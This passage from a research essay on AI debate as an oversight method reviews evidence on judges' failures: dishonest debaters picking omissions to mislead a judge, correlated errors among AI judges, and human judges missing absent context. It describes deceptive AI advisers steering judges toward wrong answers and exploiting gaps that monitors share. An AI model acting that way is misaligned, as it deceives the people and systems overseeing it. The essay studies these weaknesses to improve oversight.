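Most of the decomposition experiments used models that were trying to reach the right answer, so they lost context by accident. A dishonest debater can search for omissions that mislead the judge. *Quantilized Debate and Consultancy in Image Environments 2*, another blog post, shows this with a small program that classifies a picture from 4 of its 36 squares. A single adviser picked an answer, then chose real squares that led the program to give that answer. On all six sets of pictures, advisers that were better at selecting squares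 gave correct answers less often. When an opponent chose half the squares, accuracy stayed roughly the same as selection skill increased.

Errors that researchers plant may also be easier to find than the ones models make themselves. When Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o check school mathematics with only the relevant premises, it classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions with models' own errors. A debater looking for errors that judges miss could produce ones that are even harder to find.

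The best reason to doubt this prediction is that judges can adapt. In the picture experiment, a single adviser did about as well as a debate once the program had trained on squares that the adviser or debaters had chosen. Ought's human judges were cautious when they saw one step at a time. They rarely accepted a false claim, but they also rejected more than half of the true ones.

### AI judges

An AI judge can read the whole policy page cheaply, so it makes little sense to hide evidence from it to save effort. It can also judge the same claim twice, once with the debate and once in a fresh call with only the claim and the source. If the two verdicts differed, that would show that the debate text mattered, but not which verdict was right.

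More copies don't provide as much safety as their number suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. With *n* judges and an average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

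Using judges from different companies may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* the correlation was about the same across providers as within one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If the debaters and the judge all tend to overlook the same exception, the opposing debater won't quote it and fresh copies of the judge won't notice that it's missing.

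AI judges also need to be told how to identify genuine quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones until the researchers explained the verification system in its instructions.

### Human judges

People can't read everything, so the choice of context matters more for them. A few well-chosen quotations helped more than a little extra time, which may not change much. In pilot tests for the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference between time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

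Ought's judges often didn't notice that something was missing. A judge's confidence may be a more useful signal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, verdicts that people gave with high confidence after a debate were more reliable, so uncertain verdicts could go to a second judge with more context. Combining human verdicts by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. No method of combining AI verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with larger panels.

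### How far the evidence carries over

Much of the evidence comes from models that are now obsolete. This matters most for the first and fourth predictions, because newer models seem harder to distract. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, a wrong draft did much less harm to GPT-5 than to GPT-OSS-20B. The second and third predictions should hold up better, because even a very capable judge can't deduce a particular shop's December rule.

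Judging a claim also differs from answering a question. The claim already contains a proposed answer, which can encourage agreement, as yes-or-no questions did in Chain-of-Verification, but checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Because these differences have opposite effects, the 3.8-point loss from isolation in 2023 can't be used to estimate the loss for a leaf judge. The break-even share of about 35% misleading suggestions can't be used either, because a debate always supplies a case for each side.

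The weakest part of the inference is the move from cooperating advisers to opposing debaters. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers worked together to reduce their disagreements to simple points that a judge could check, and judges' accuracy rose by an average of 12.9%. This shows that small claims can help a weak judge when both advisers try to find the point that matters, but a debater who expects to lose on that point has an incentive to steer the judge to a different one.

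The evidence is not enough to predict how often a real debate would end at a claim whose context is missing, or whether people or AI systems would judge such claims better. It also can't show whether, with training, debaters would learn to exploit missing context faster than their opponents would learn to supply it.
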